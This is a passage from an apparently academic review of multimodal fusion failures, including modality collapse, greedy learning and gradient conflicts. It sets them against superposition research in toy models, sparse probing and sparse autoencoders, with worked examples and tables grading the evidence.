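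- **Group sparsity** encourages patches in the same region to activate the same latents. In its general form, the penalty is the square root of the summed squared activities of each latent, added up over all latents. If two patches activate one latent with a value of 1 each, it is √2, or 1.41. If they activate different latents, it is 2.
- **Exclusive sparsity** encourages different regions to activate different latents. Its general form squares the total activity of each latent. One latent that is active with a value of 1 in two regions costs 4, while a separate latent for each region costs 2 in total.

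At layer 15, the penalties raised the overlap between the patches that activated a latent and the corresponding visual region from 0.516 to 0.594, where 1 is a perfect match. They also increased the share of latents whose images and texts had a consistent explanation, by 4.3% at layer 5. Language models wrote and compared these explanations, so some errors are likely.

The penalties applied only to image patches, but monosemanticity also improved for text. Qwen2.5-VL itself did not change, so at least part of the apparent polysemanticity came from the SAE. Any count of polysemantic latents in a shared layer, including latents that seem to mix unrelated images and words, may therefore partly reflect the SAE rather than the model.

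Token type is also an imperfect guide to where a feature comes from. By the middle layers, attention may have copied image information to the word positions. A latent that is active on the word "it" could represent the dog in the picture, but a score based on token type would count it as text. To trace the source, one could replace the image and the question separately, as with the two inputs of the hospital model, and record which latents change at the text positions. A single vector at these positions can hold features from both inputs, so this is where a shared transformer most resembles a fusion head.

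## Can a model ignore an input without sharing neurons between modalities?

A network can learn to rely almost entirely on one modality, even if no hidden neuron is shared between modalities, because that modality reduces the training error faster. Researchers have also attributed this reliance to overfitting, conflicting gradients and the random starting weights. Most of these explanations predate Chaudhuri and colleagues' theory that noisy features of one modality mask predictive features of another in shared neurons.

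### Two streams and no shared neuron

Suppose a linear model adds two streams that carry the same label y, which is 1 or −1, at strengths 2 and 1:

x₁ = 2y and x₂ = y

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (2w₁ + w₂)y

Let r = 1 − 2w₁ − w₂ be the remaining error. With squared error, gradient descent changes w₁ in proportion to 2r and w₂ in proportion to r. If both start at zero, w₁ is always twice w₂, and training ends at w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.2. The first stream then supplies 2 × 0.4, or 80%, of the prediction, and the second supplies 20%. The model has no hidden units, so this imbalance arises without polysemanticity. Other weights would fit the data equally well, including weights that draw half the prediction from each stream.

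An extra layer makes the imbalance much worse, even though no unit serves both streams. Each stream has its own hidden unit with no activation function, so it passes through two weights in turn. Each weight now grows at a rate proportional to the other weight on its path, which compounds any early lead. If all four weights start at 0.01, the first stream ends up contributing 99.3% of the prediction and the second 0.7%. If they start at 0.1, the shares are 93% and 7%.

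Whether the neglect lasts depends on what the second stream adds. Suppose the target is a + b, where a and b are independent, and the streams carry 2a and b. The first stream cannot reduce the error in b, so the model eventually learns the second stream too. With starting weights of 0.01, however, the model at one point has learned 97% of a and only 4% of b. Stopping training then would leave a collapse that further training would have ended.

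In deep linear networks generally, the one-modality phase lasts longer when the streams meet at a deeper layer. In *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos (2026) draw on a proof by Zhang and colleagues that this phase can leave a lasting bias. This is a particular risk in networks with far more parameters than they need, because they can use the first modality to memorise training examples that it does not really explain. Little error then remains for the network to correct using the second modality.

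### Learning the easiest modality first

Wu and colleagues gave this tendency a name, the greedy learner hypothesis, in *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022). According to the hypothesis, a multimodal network relies on the modality from which it can learn fastest. They measured the imbalance with a conditional utilisation rate, which Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout (2025), in *MILES*, later adapted as

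u_A = (M_AB − M_B)/M_AB

where M_AB is the accuracy of the fused model and M_B is the accuracy with modality B alone. If the fused model scores 80%, A alone 76% and B alone 40%, then u_A is 0.5 and u_B is 0.05. The measure can miss an imbalance when the streams are redundant. In the 80/20 model, either stream alone gives the correct sign for every example, so both rates are 0.

The easiest modality to learn may not be the most useful. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) reproduces this "superficial modality preference" in a toy late-fusion model, which quickly learns the modality that does less to reduce the fused error. The preference comes from the statistics of the data. In the two-layer model above, a stream's initial growth depends on its covariance with the label, which increases with the scale of the input. A noisy stream with a correlation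 of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 3 has a covariance of 1.5, while a perfect copy of the label has a covariance of 1, so the model learns the noisy stream first.

Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout observed a similar pattern on pairs of handwritten and spoken digits. Models trained separately reached 99.0% accuracy on the images and 88.9% on the sound. When trained jointly, however, the network relied on the sound, and its image encoder performed well below what it could achieve when trained alone.

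*SiMO* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the deeper cause is how directly a modality presents the information a task needs. LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, gives a driving system the positions of objects almost directly, whereas the network has to infer depth from a camera image. This is a hypothesis, based partly on the fact that LiDAR models converge faster.

Separate paths do not protect the slower modality, because both encoders still learn from the same prediction error. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma*, formalise this for graphs whose nodes have text and images, such as products in an online shop. For each node, they bound the expected size of the gradient that reaches the weaker encoder by

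η × |r| × C

where r is again the remaining error and C is a constant. The factor η describes how much the layers in between weaken the signal. A path that bypasses those layers has η = 1, but the bound still shrinks to zero as the stronger modality removes the error. The harm depends on timing: the weaker encoder suffers only if the error disappears before it has learned its features. Yan and colleagues' remedy is to give each modality its own prediction loss, which stays large until that modality has been learned.

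### Competition and the starting point

In *Modality Competition* (2022), Huang, Lin and colleagues proved that when certain late-fusion ReLU networks are trained jointly, some encoders fail to learn the features of their modality. Part of the cause is the random starting weights. For each class, these weights put one modality's encoder closer to the right features, and training amplifies that advantage until the modality dominates. The stronger modality overall can therefore lose in some classes.

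Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion*, extended this analysis to networks whose encoders first train separately. They define a modality's competitive strength for a class by how well the encoder's weights already match the true features and how strong the signal in the data is. Separate training can preserve, worsen or reverse the imbalance in strength between modalities. If it makes the strengths roughly equal, competition does not start, and the guaranteed bound on the test error falls from order 1/K to order 1/K² for K classes. For ten classes, ignoring constants, the bound falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

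These networks also show that modalities can compete without sharing encoder neurons. Each encoder has its own neurons, and the model adds the encoders' outputs before applying a linear classifier. A coordinate of the sum can receive evidence for the same class from both modalities, as in a multimodal neuron, but this is different from unrelated features sharing a coordinate.

Tang and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters on CREMA-D, a set of video clips in which actors express six emotions. They trained the audio encoder alone for five epochs and varied how long they trained the visual encoder. Increasing the visual encoder's training from one epoch to 100 raised the fused model's final accuracy from 60.1% to 81.3%. Some of this gain could simply reflect a better-trained visual encoder, since the total amount of visual training also increased.

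*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) is less favourable to separate training. In its experiments on stereo and multi-view images, early training had lasting effects on how networks combined the sources, even though the sources were equally informative. It recommends joint training from the outset, because separately trained encoders may miss information that exists only in the combination of sources. The results are compatible if the need for joint training depends on the task. The face and the voice in CREMA-D each reveal much about the emotion, whereas neither image is informative alone when the task is to judge whether two images match. Tang and colleagues try to handle such cases by ending separate training when their estimate of the combined information peaks.

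### Gradients that pull in different directions

*Mitigating Modality Collapse in Multimodal VAEs via Impartial Optimization* (Javaloy, Meghdadi and Valera, 2022) studies variational autoencoders, generative models that compress data into a code and reconstruct the data from it. In these models, modality collapse means reconstructing some modalities well and neglecting others, so it concerns outputs as much as inputs. The decoder computes a shared vector, and separate heads turn it into outputs such as an image or a caption. During training, every head sends a gradient back to the shared weights, and the sum of these gradients determines how the weights change.

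The sum can favour one modality at the expense of another. Suppose moving the shared vector along (10, 0) would improve the image most, and moving it along (−1, 1) would improve the caption most. These directions sum to (9, 1). The inner product of the sum with the caption's direction is −9 + 1 = −8, so a small step along the sum makes the caption worse. Scaling both directions to length 1 before adding them gives about (0.29, 0.71), and a small step along this sum improves both.

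Javaloy and colleagues apply these corrections wherever a computation splits by modality and merges again. Some corrections adjust only the sizes of the gradients, and others also change their directions. The method improved reconstruction across several models and datasets, although no single correction was best everywhere. Conflict between gradients requires shared weights but not polysemantic neurons, though a neuron that serves unrelated features may receive opposing gradients for them.

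A more drastic solution is to stop sharing most of the weights. In *MOSAIC*, Chowdhury, Sun and colleagues (2026) divided a transformer into one partition per modality and trained each partition with a loss weighted by how much the tasks depend on that modality. On four tasks in a corpus of everyday Japanese conversation, their model's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 7.4 points higher than a fusion baseline's, with 72% fewer parameters in its main network.

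The architecture resembles the proposed fusion head with separate neurons, because each feed-forward neuron receives input from only one partition. But later attention layers carry information between partitions, so a neuron assigned to speech may still respond to the text. Chowdhury and colleagues changed the losses as well as the architecture, so the gain could come from fewer gradient conflicts, less overfitting or less sharing of neurons.

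### Overfitting at different rates

In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) found that adding modalities lowered a network's accuracy on Kinetics, a dataset of 400 human actions. Accuracy was 72.6% with video frames alone, 71.4% with sound added, and 70.0% with both sound and optical flow, which describes movement between frames. The combined networks usually fitted the training data better but did worse on new videos. Wang and colleagues identified two causes. A multimodal network has more capacity to overfit, and its modalities start to overfit at different times, so no single training schedule suits them all.

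Their remedy, Gradient-Blending, gives each modality its own classifier and loss, and keeps another loss for the fused prediction. Each loss has a weight proportional to

G/O²

where G is the recent improvement on held-out data and O is the growth of the gap between training and held-out performance. For example, a modality with G = 0.2 and O = 0.1 gets eight times the weight of one with G = 0.1 and O = 0.2. With weights recomputed during training, the combination of video and sound reached 75.8%.

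Overfitting explains poor fusion better than it explains neglect. A network that completely ignored the sound should have matched the 72.6% that video alone achieved. The combined network scored lower, which suggests that it used the sound, including patterns that held only in the training set. Overfitting could still make the network neglect useful features if memorising patterns removes the error it would have learned those features from.

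### Whether balancing the modalities helps

Slowing down a modality that learns too quickly should help the others. Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout's learning-rate scheduler compares the utilisation rates after every epoch and reduces the dominant modality's learning rate when the difference is too large. It outperformed seven other methods on four multimodal tasks. The training also includes a separate prediction loss for each encoder, so the adjusted learning rates may not account for all of the improvement.

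Kaffeza and colleagues found much less benefit when they compared four families of balancing methods on the sentiment datasets CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI. For audio and video on CMU-MOSI, a baseline that concatenated the encoders' outputs without balancing scored 54.9%, and every balancing method scored 1.2 to 7.6 percentage points lower. For text and video on the same dataset, the best balancing method gained 1.2 points, slightly less than the 1.4 points gained by training each encoder alone before joint training. On CMU-MOSEI, every balancing method stayed within a percentage point of the baseline.

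They argue that the methods measure the wrong thing. A modality that fits the training data quickly does not necessarily contribute to correct predictions on new data, so slowing it down may sacrifice useful information. They recommend judging modalities by their contribution to held-out performance. But gains from balancing are hard to demonstrate on sentiment datasets. Text is by far the strongest modality in both, and audio added little, so the baseline may have neglected few features that balancing could recover. The comparison also did not include Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout's scheduler.

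### When fusion harms the stronger modality

The accounts so far mostly concern networks that fail to use a weak modality. Kenneth and colleagues instead describe damage to the strongest modality, which their inverted asymmetric fusion shields. Under symmetric fusion, the accuracy of the strongest modality's pathway was lower by an average of 11.6 percentage points across seven settings, with drops ranging from less than one point to almost 20.

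This could mean that noise from the weaker modalities had damaged the strong representation, which would fit the version of the polysemantic theory in Chaudhuri and colleagues' talk. But Kenneth and colleagues also suggest a less dramatic explanation, that the classifier in symmetric fusion may be badly matched to the output of one pathway alone because it learns from several together. In a plot of the text features, the examples had a similar overall arrangement under both kinds of fusion, although symmetric fusion produced many more errors.

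Suppose each of two pathways outputs 3 for "funny" and 1 for "not funny". Their sum is 6 or 2, so a classifier might use a threshold of 4. Given only one pathway, the same classifier receives 3 or 1 and always predicts "not funny". With balanced classes, its accuracy is 50%, although a threshold of 2 would restore it to 100%. Wen and colleagues identify the same problem in driving systems, where components trained on fused LiDAR and camera features fail when they receive features from only one sensor.

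Inverted asymmetric fusion cannot show the measured 11.6-point drop in accuracy, because it sends the strong representation unchanged to a frozen copy of its original classifier. That pathway's preserved accuracy is therefore not evidence that symmetric fusion destroys information. Training a new classifier on the text pathway after symmetric fusion would show how much of the drop comes from a mismatch between the fused representation and the frozen classifier.

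### What each account predicts

Four changes to a fused model could help distinguish between the explanations. Few of the papers discuss all four, so most entries in the table are inferred from the proposed mechanisms.

| Explanation | Wider fusion head | Less noise in the weak modality | Balanced learning rates | Features occur together less often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared neurons | Helps if crowding causes the sharing | Helps most when neurons are shared | No direct effect | Helps by reducing interference |
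| Different rates of overfitting | Tends to hurt | Helps on new data | Helps if the rates reflect overfitting | No clear prediction |
| Conflicting gradients | Helps only if modalities use separate weights | Little effect on a lasting conflict | Helps with differences in size, not direction | Little effect, because gradients add up across examples |
| Greedy learning | No direct effect | Helps, but a difference in speed remains | Helps | Helps if the weak modality is sometimes the only guide |
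| Competition between encoders | No direct effect | Helps if it strengthens the early signal | Helps if it offsets the initial advantage | Helps for the same reason as in greedy learning |
| Early one-modality phase | Little effect, unlike a change in fusion depth | May not shorten the phase | Shortens the phase | Can make a lasting bias temporary |

The 80/20 model illustrates several of these entries. If the second stream contains independent noise, its best weight is zero, because the first stream already determines the label. Removing the noise restores its share only to 20%. Quadrupling the second stream's learning rate makes the shares equal. If 80% of examples contain both streams, 10% only the first and 10% only the second, gradient descent gives both streams a contribution of 0.53, whatever the starting weights, because the model must also predict the label when either stream is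 missing.

Reducing co-occurrence therefore distinguishes greedy learning from shared neurons only if the experiment tests features that predict the same label separately from unrelated features. Both theories can predict an improvement when features that predict the same label occur together less often. Only the shared-neuron theory clearly predicts an improvement when the features are unrelated, such as a siren and a zebra, and each remains equally useful for the label.

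Researchers have carried out only some of these experiments:

- **Wider head.** No published study appears to have varied the width of a fusion head with fixed encoders and measured collapse. Wang and colleagues found that fusion at a middle layer, with 37% fewer parameters, was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than late fusion. This fits the overfitting account, but the experiment also changed where the modalities met.
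- **Less noise.** Every account except conflicting gradients can accommodate the noise experiments of Chaudhuri and colleagues, which had no control with separate neurons.
- **Balanced learning rates.** This is the best-tested change, with the mixed results described above.
- **Less co-occurrence.** The nearest test removes whole modalities at random. Kenneth and colleagues hid at least one modality in 60% of training samples after a warm-up period. Without this step, accuracy on their humour dataset was 2.2 to 2.3 points lower, but the spread across test folds was larger.

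### Several causes in sequence

The mechanisms can reinforce one another. Suppose the outcome in the hospital model is easier to predict from the notes than from the laboratory values. The network learns from the notes first, and the error shrinks before the laboratory encoder has learned much. The remaining large errors are often for unusual patients, so the encoder may fit accidental patterns in their blood tests. Its output is then noisy, and the fusion head gives it little weight, which further weakens the encoder's training signal.

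Sharing neurons could either prolong the neglect of laboratory features or result from it. If the head has already devoted its few strong directions to the notes, laboratory features can only overlap with those directions, and interference may prevent a later recovery. Alternatively, the laboratory features may share neurons because the network never learned them well enough to give them their own directions. In that case, removing the sharing afterwards would do little to improve the encoder.

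Four versions of the small fusion head proposed earlier, combining shared or separate neurons with ordinary or balanced learning rates, could test these possibilities. If separate neurons prevent collapse at ordinary learning rates, sharing is part of the cause. If they help only with balanced rates, slow learning is the first obstacle and interference the second. If collapse depends only on the learning rates, sharing neurons is not a cause. Recording when each feature becomes readable and when it begins to share a neuron would show which happens first.

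## How does this compare with superposition in single-input networks?

Research on single-input networks supports the general idea that unrelated features can share neurons and interfere with each other, but it gives little support to the specific causes that Chaudhuri and colleagues propose. In the toy models, features share dimensions because they are sparse and outnumber the dimensions. The layer keeps its full rank, useless features tend to disappear, and sharing lowers the loss. The fusion theory differs on all of these points. The evidence for it is also weaker than the evidence for superposition in language models, which has large gaps of its own.

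### Sparse features or more modalities?

In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, greater sparsity can make features share dimensions even if the number of features and dimensions stays the same. Chaudhuri and colleagues instead emphasise the number of modalities and the low-rank bias of training. None of their lemmas or theorems includes a variable for how often a feature is active, so they treat a rare phrase in the notes the same way as a potassium level that every patient has. Rare features, however, can share neurons with much less interference.

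The accounts also differ on what happens when a fusion head receives another modality. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features that the network stored, but adding features made little difference once they greatly outnumbered the dimensions. If a crowded fusion head behaved in the same way, the features of a new, equally sparse modality would compete with the old ones for space, and the head would drop more features rather than pack them more tightly. A modality's features could therefore be dropped even if no noise masked them.

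Chaudhuri and colleagues also apply their theory to heads with more dimensions than they need, where they attribute interference to "faulty capacity allocation". They take the concept of capacity from Scherlis and colleagues, but in that earlier work the allocation minimises the loss, and features share dimensions because there are too few. Sharing in a layer with spare dimensions therefore needs another explanation. The random initial weights that Lecomte and colleagues studied could cause it without a low-rank bias.

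The toy models are a limited guide to fusion because they reconstruct their inputs, whereas a fusion head computes a prediction from them. Shi and colleagues review experiments on computation in which a network with 50 hidden neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that the network beat a baseline that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the target contained an unintended linear term and that the advantage disappeared without it.

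Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a similar network on the clean target and found that the loss function determined whether it dropped features or developed polysemantic neurons. With squared error, the network served half the features and dropped the others. With errors raised to the fourth power, it spread its errors over all the features, and each neuron served 10 to 12 of them. Classifiers such as the hospital model usually train with cross-entropy, which these experiments did not cover.

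### Superposition does not lower the rank

Five features arranged as a pentagon in a plane still use both of its dimensions. If the features are independent and equally variable, the activations vary by the same amount in every direction. After one subtracts the average activation, the two singular values are therefore equal and the effective rank is 2. Other arrangements give the following results:

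| Arrangement | Features stored | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 1 | 1 |
| One opposite pair | 2 | 1 |
| Two directions at right angles | 2 | 2 |
| Two opposite pairs | 4 | 2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 |

A layer can go from storing two features to storing five without any change in rank. Its rank can also fall without superposition, for example when a network that represents two features at right angles stops representing one of them. So the falling ranks that Chaudhuri and colleagues measured in fused representations are not evidence that features share neurons.

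"Low rank" can mean low compared with the number of features or low compared with the number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues define a representation as being in superposition if WᵀW, the matrix of inner products between all pairs of feature directions, has no inverse. For the pentagon, WᵀW is a 5-by-5 matrix of rank 2, which is low compared with the number of features but is the highest rank possible in a two-dimensional layer. The fusion theory, by contrast, concerns a head that uses fewer directions than it has neurons.

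A low-rank bias can nevertheless cause superposition. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on how much d directions of length 1 must overlap in m dimensions, where d is larger than m. The squared inner products between different directions add up to at least

d(d − m)/m

If training confines the features to r dimensions, r replaces m. For example, a layer with 400 neurons has room for 100 features at right angles. If training confined those features to 50 dimensions, their root-mean-square inner product would be at least 0.10. With 10 dimensions, it would be at least 0.30.

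This is the most plausible link between the low-rank bias and shared neurons, but it assumes that the network keeps all 100 features. The network could instead keep 50 of them at right angles to each other and drop the rest. Whether a given rank is a bottleneck also depends on how many features the layer has to represent, and Chaudhuri and colleagues did not estimate that number for their fused representations.

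Mixing can even raise the rank. Suppose one neuron outputs a, which is 1 if a patient takes a certain drug and 0 otherwise, and another outputs b, which is 1 if the patient's potassium is high and 0 otherwise. No linear classifier can use these two neurons to identify the patients with exactly one of the two properties. A third neuron that outputs ab, which is 1 only when both properties are present, adds a dimension and lets a linear classifier identify them, because a + b − 2ab is 1 for exactly those patients.

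Neuroscientists call such responses nonlinear mixed selectivity. According to Shi and colleagues, Rigotti and colleagues (2013) found that activity in the prefrontal cortex had more dimensions than activity in a simulated population of unmixed neurons, although Rigotti's team had to enlarge the recorded population by resampling. A fusion head that learns interactions between modalities may also need neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity.

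### What keeps useless features in the network?

The fusion theory needs noisy features to persist, but the toy model tends to remove features of no importance. The linear version of its loss shows why. A noisy feature with importance 0 and direction w_ε contributes only

Σⱼ Iⱼ(w_ε·wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over the useful features. Storing the noise brings no benefit, and any overlap with a useful feature that the network stores raises the loss. If the useful features fill the layer, the loss is lowest when w_ε is zero. If there are spare dimensions, the part of w_ε at right angles to the useful features has no effect on the loss. Noise from the starting weights can then survive there, but it doesn't mask anything.

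A low-rank bias gives the network no reason to keep the noise either. Noise with a direction of its own adds to the rank, so the bias favours removing it. If noise shares a direction with a useful feature, the network can remove the noise without changing the rank and make better predictions as a result. Something else has to keep the noise in place:

- **The encoder combines it with a signal.** If the laboratory encoder outputs only the sum b + ε, the fusion head has to accept the noise along with the signal. The toy model excludes this case because it receives every feature as a separate input.
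- **The training objective rewards it.** A generative model such as MMVAE has to reconstruct handwritten digits, so it needs to represent the thickness of the strokes, even if this carries no information about which digit it is.
- **The network overfits.** A feature that carries no information about new patients can still reduce the error on the training set.
- **It cancels other noise.** In the earlier example of the hospital ward, the ward feature has positive importance because the head can use it to clean up the notes encoding.

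Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that their remedies give noisy features dedicated dimensions, which the fusion head can then use for denoising. In the toy model, a dimension dedicated to a feature of no importance would be wasted. Cancellation may explain why such a dimension could help in a fusion network. It is useful only if the same noise also contaminates a useful feature, where the fusion head can cancel it.

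An experiment with a small fusion head could separate some of these causes. If the noise disappears when the encoders output it separately from the signal, but persists when they output only the sum of the two, the problem lies in the encoders. If the noise persists in both cases but shrinks as the training set grows, overfitting is the more likely cause.

### A compromise or a defect?

Whether sharing a dimension counts as a benefit or a defect depends on what it is compared with. In the earlier video example, storing the siren and the zebra in one dimension loses far less than dropping either one, but a second dimension would avoid any loss. The toy-model literature mostly compares sharing with dropping a feature, while Chaudhuri and colleagues compare it with using a separate dimension, so they can judge the same neuron differently and both be right.

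The claims also concern different outcomes. In the toy model, superposition lowers the total loss, but some features may still be represented poorly. If a fusion head drops a few laboratory features to store many more from the notes, the total loss may fall even though the model makes little use of the laboratory data. Calling this a defect requires showing that the same head could do better with another arrangement, or that performance with missing notes matters more than its weight in the training loss.

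Evidence for wider benefits is limited. Shi and colleagues found no general result that superposition improves generalisation or lets networks learn from fewer examples. They do describe a constructed model by Chen and colleagues (2026) in which the loss fell faster during training with superposition, with a fitted exponent up to ten times as large as without it.

### Harm within one modality

Superposition can make a network easier to attack even when it performs well on ordinary inputs. An attacker can change an input slightly along many overlapping directions, so that small amounts of interference add up. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. In experiments by Stevinson and colleagues (2026), reported by Shi and colleagues, the learned directions became orthogonal once the layer had as many dimensions as classes,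 and none of 1,000 attacks then succeeded. However, these attacks rely on inputs designed to cause errors, whereas modality collapse is supposed to occur on ordinary data.

In their 2025 study of CLIP's image encoder, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues examined ordinary errors. CLIP often confuses which attribute belongs to which object. For example, given a picture of a red square and a green circle and the prompt "a green square", a map of the image regions that influenced the match highlighted both objects. To see whether shared units might be responsible, they computed the sharing score described earlier over the 1,000 most selective units. CLIP confused pairs with higher scores more often and tended to place their clusters closer together in its output.

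The design has two problems besides the weak correlation and the flaws already noted in the score. First, choosing the most selective units leaves out those that respond to many features, where interference might be greatest. Second, visual similarity could produce the result. Pentagons and hexagons look alike, so they may activate the same units and have similar embeddings even if the shared units cause no confusion. Switching off the shared units, or changing the weights so that each unit responds to one feature, would directly test whether sharing causes the confusion.

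Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, tried to suppress interference in small image classifiers. They built several classifiers with the same overall structure but different repeating blocks, and added a function called SoLU to each block:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

SoLU strengthens large activations relative to small ones. An activation of 2 is twice as large as an activation of 1 before SoLU and about 5.4 times as large afterwards. This should penalise networks that spread features thinly over many neurons. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell by very different amounts:

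| Block design | Normalisation | Drop in accuracy with SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted bottleneck (MobileNetV2 and V3) | Batch | Nearly 50% |
| Sandglass (MobileNeXt) | Batch | 42% |
| Inverted bottleneck | Layer | 17% |
| ConvNeXt | Batch | 6% |
| Sandglass | Layer | 4% |
| ConvNeXt | Layer | 1% |

Hollard and colleagues conclude that the designs with large drops rely on interference, and that this makes them inefficient at very small sizes. They combined the features of the more robust designs in a new block, NoDepth Bottleneck. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, it performed about as well as MobileNetV1 at the smallest sizes and better than MobileNetV2 and V3.

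The large drops in accuracy with SoLU do not clearly show that interference is harmful. The interference that SoLU suppresses may have been useful to the network, and SoLU may also disrupt some designs for other reasons. In MobileNetV3, the channels' feature maps were mostly close to right angles to each other without SoLU and became more aligned with each other when it was used, whereas suppressing interference should make them less aligned. The success of NoDepth Bottleneck is not clear evidence of harm from interference either, because the block changes several parts of the design at once.

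Kong and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues review, intervened more directly by splitting neurons into several sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. This lowered measures of polysemanticity and raised accuracy, especially where neurons represented many features. Random splits worked almost as well, so the gain did not require knowing which features to separate. The same method could test the fusion theory. Splitting neurons at random should help somewhat if crowding is the problem, while splitting them by modality should help more if the harm comes specifically from mixing modalities.

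### Sparse probing in language models

The clearest examples of shared neurons in trained language models come from Gurnee and colleagues. They studied seven open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained probes to detect more than 100 features of the text. They limited how many neurons each probe could use, lowering the limit from 256 to 1. A feature that a probe can detect with a single neuron is more localised than one that needs dozens.

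"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" searched the early layers of language models for neurons that respond to one of 21 compound terms, such as "social security", but not to either word in other combinations. Many neurons separated a term from those other combinations almost perfectly, but they also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other observed word combination.

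As a simplified example, suppose that three neurons all respond to "social security", and that each also responds to one other phrase, different for each neuron. Their activations sum to 3 for "social security" and 1 for any of the other phrases. The sum identifies "social security" because only one two-word phrase can end at a given word. In a fusion head, however, unrelated features from several inputs can be present at once. If the three other features were all present, the sum would also be 3, so it would not distinguish them from the target.

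Higher-level features sometimes seemed to have dedicated neurons. In the smallest model, setting one neuron for French text to zero raised the loss on French by 8% and barely affected other languages. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. These experiments give causal evidence about individual neurons, though a single neuron may contribute little in a large network.

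The study also shows how easily probe results can mislead. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the wider data, and section headings accounted for the rest. A feature that requires several neurons is not necessarily in superposition. A network might represent "living female soccer player" with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. Shi and colleagues note that the results for compound terms could have a similar explanation, and that the study did not try to show that a layer held more recoverable features than neurons.

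### What sparse autoencoders have and have not established

Templeton and colleagues tested whether SAE latents in Claude 3 Sonnet matched their descriptions and affected the model's behaviour. For a few latents with simple interpretations, Claude 3 Opus rated how closely the text that activated each latent fitted its description, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clear match. Changing the activity of some latents also changed the model's output in ways that fitted their interpretations. But the researchers acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to tell whether it faithfully captured the model's computations.

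Larger dictionaries can reveal more of the network's features, but they can also have a larger share of inactive latents. The share that was never active in the test sample rose from about 2% in the SAE with 1 million latents to 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the largest. The researchers expected better training methods to reduce these shares.

The most serious warning in the survey by Shi and colleagues comes from Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who found that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score is therefore not enough to show that an SAE has found the directions that the network uses, and any SAE study of a fusion head would need a similar control. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found a related problem with labels, since the inputs that most activated random directions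 formed coherent patterns about as often as the inputs that most activated trained neurons.

An SAE can also assign too many latents to directions that the network hardly uses. In a comparison by Shi and colleagues, an SAE trained to reconstruct activations devoted 593 latents to a cluster around one high-variance direction, while a version that also took account of the model's output devoted only two. Replacing the activity along this direction with values from other inputs at tokens after the first barely changed the output. In a fusion head, strong noise from one modality could similarly attract many latents even if the classifier didn't use it.

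Some SAE studies use latents to explain a computation. In a small Pythia model, Marks and colleagues (2025) found that about 100 latents explained most of the behaviour on a grammar task, but it took roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. However, the circuits they interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 means a circuit fully reproduces the behaviour. Parts of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct were also essential to the model.

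### Grading the evidence on one scale

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, caution that researchers must consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network. The six levels of claim that Shi and colleagues distinguish make this caution more precise. Applied to the evidence so far, they give the following grades:

| Claim about a feature | Small networks with known features | Trained language models | Fusion heads |
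|---|---|---|---|
| The activations carry information about it | Established | Established for many features | Not established for any named feature |
| A given kind of decoder can read it accurately | Established | Established for many features | Not established |
| Researchers have identified its direction | Established, since the weights are known | Candidate directions only | Not established |
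| A reconstruction can replace the activations and preserve behaviour | Supported in one small network | Partly established | Not tested |
| Changing it changes behaviour in the expected way | Established in a few cases | Established for some neurons and latents | Not tested for individual features |
| The explanation predicts new behaviour | Supported in one small network | Partial evidence on narrow tasks | Not tested |

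Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a small network with fourth-power errors. An approximation of its weights that used only three numbers came within a factor of 1.13 of the trained loss. When they moved one feature's pattern of activity to the neurons of another, the strongest output changed to the other feature in every pair they tested. A similar experiment would be possible in a small fusion head, since the experimenter would know which neurons belonged to each feature's code.

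EBR's improvements do not raise the grade for fusion heads. EBR is an intervention, but it retrains whole encoders, so better predictions do not show what any particular feature contributes. The CLIP study by Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues reaches at least the lowest level, because some units' activations depended on known shapes and colours. The study did not test whether changing any of the units would reduce confusion between attributes.

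Even for language models, the grades concern individual features and do not establish superposition in the strict sense, which requires that features overlap and can still be read out accurately. To show that features overlap because the layer has too few dimensions, researchers would also have to recover more features than the layer has dimensions. Sparse probing has not provided such a count, and researchers cannot use the number of latents in an SAE instead, because some latents duplicate each other or represent only part of a feature.
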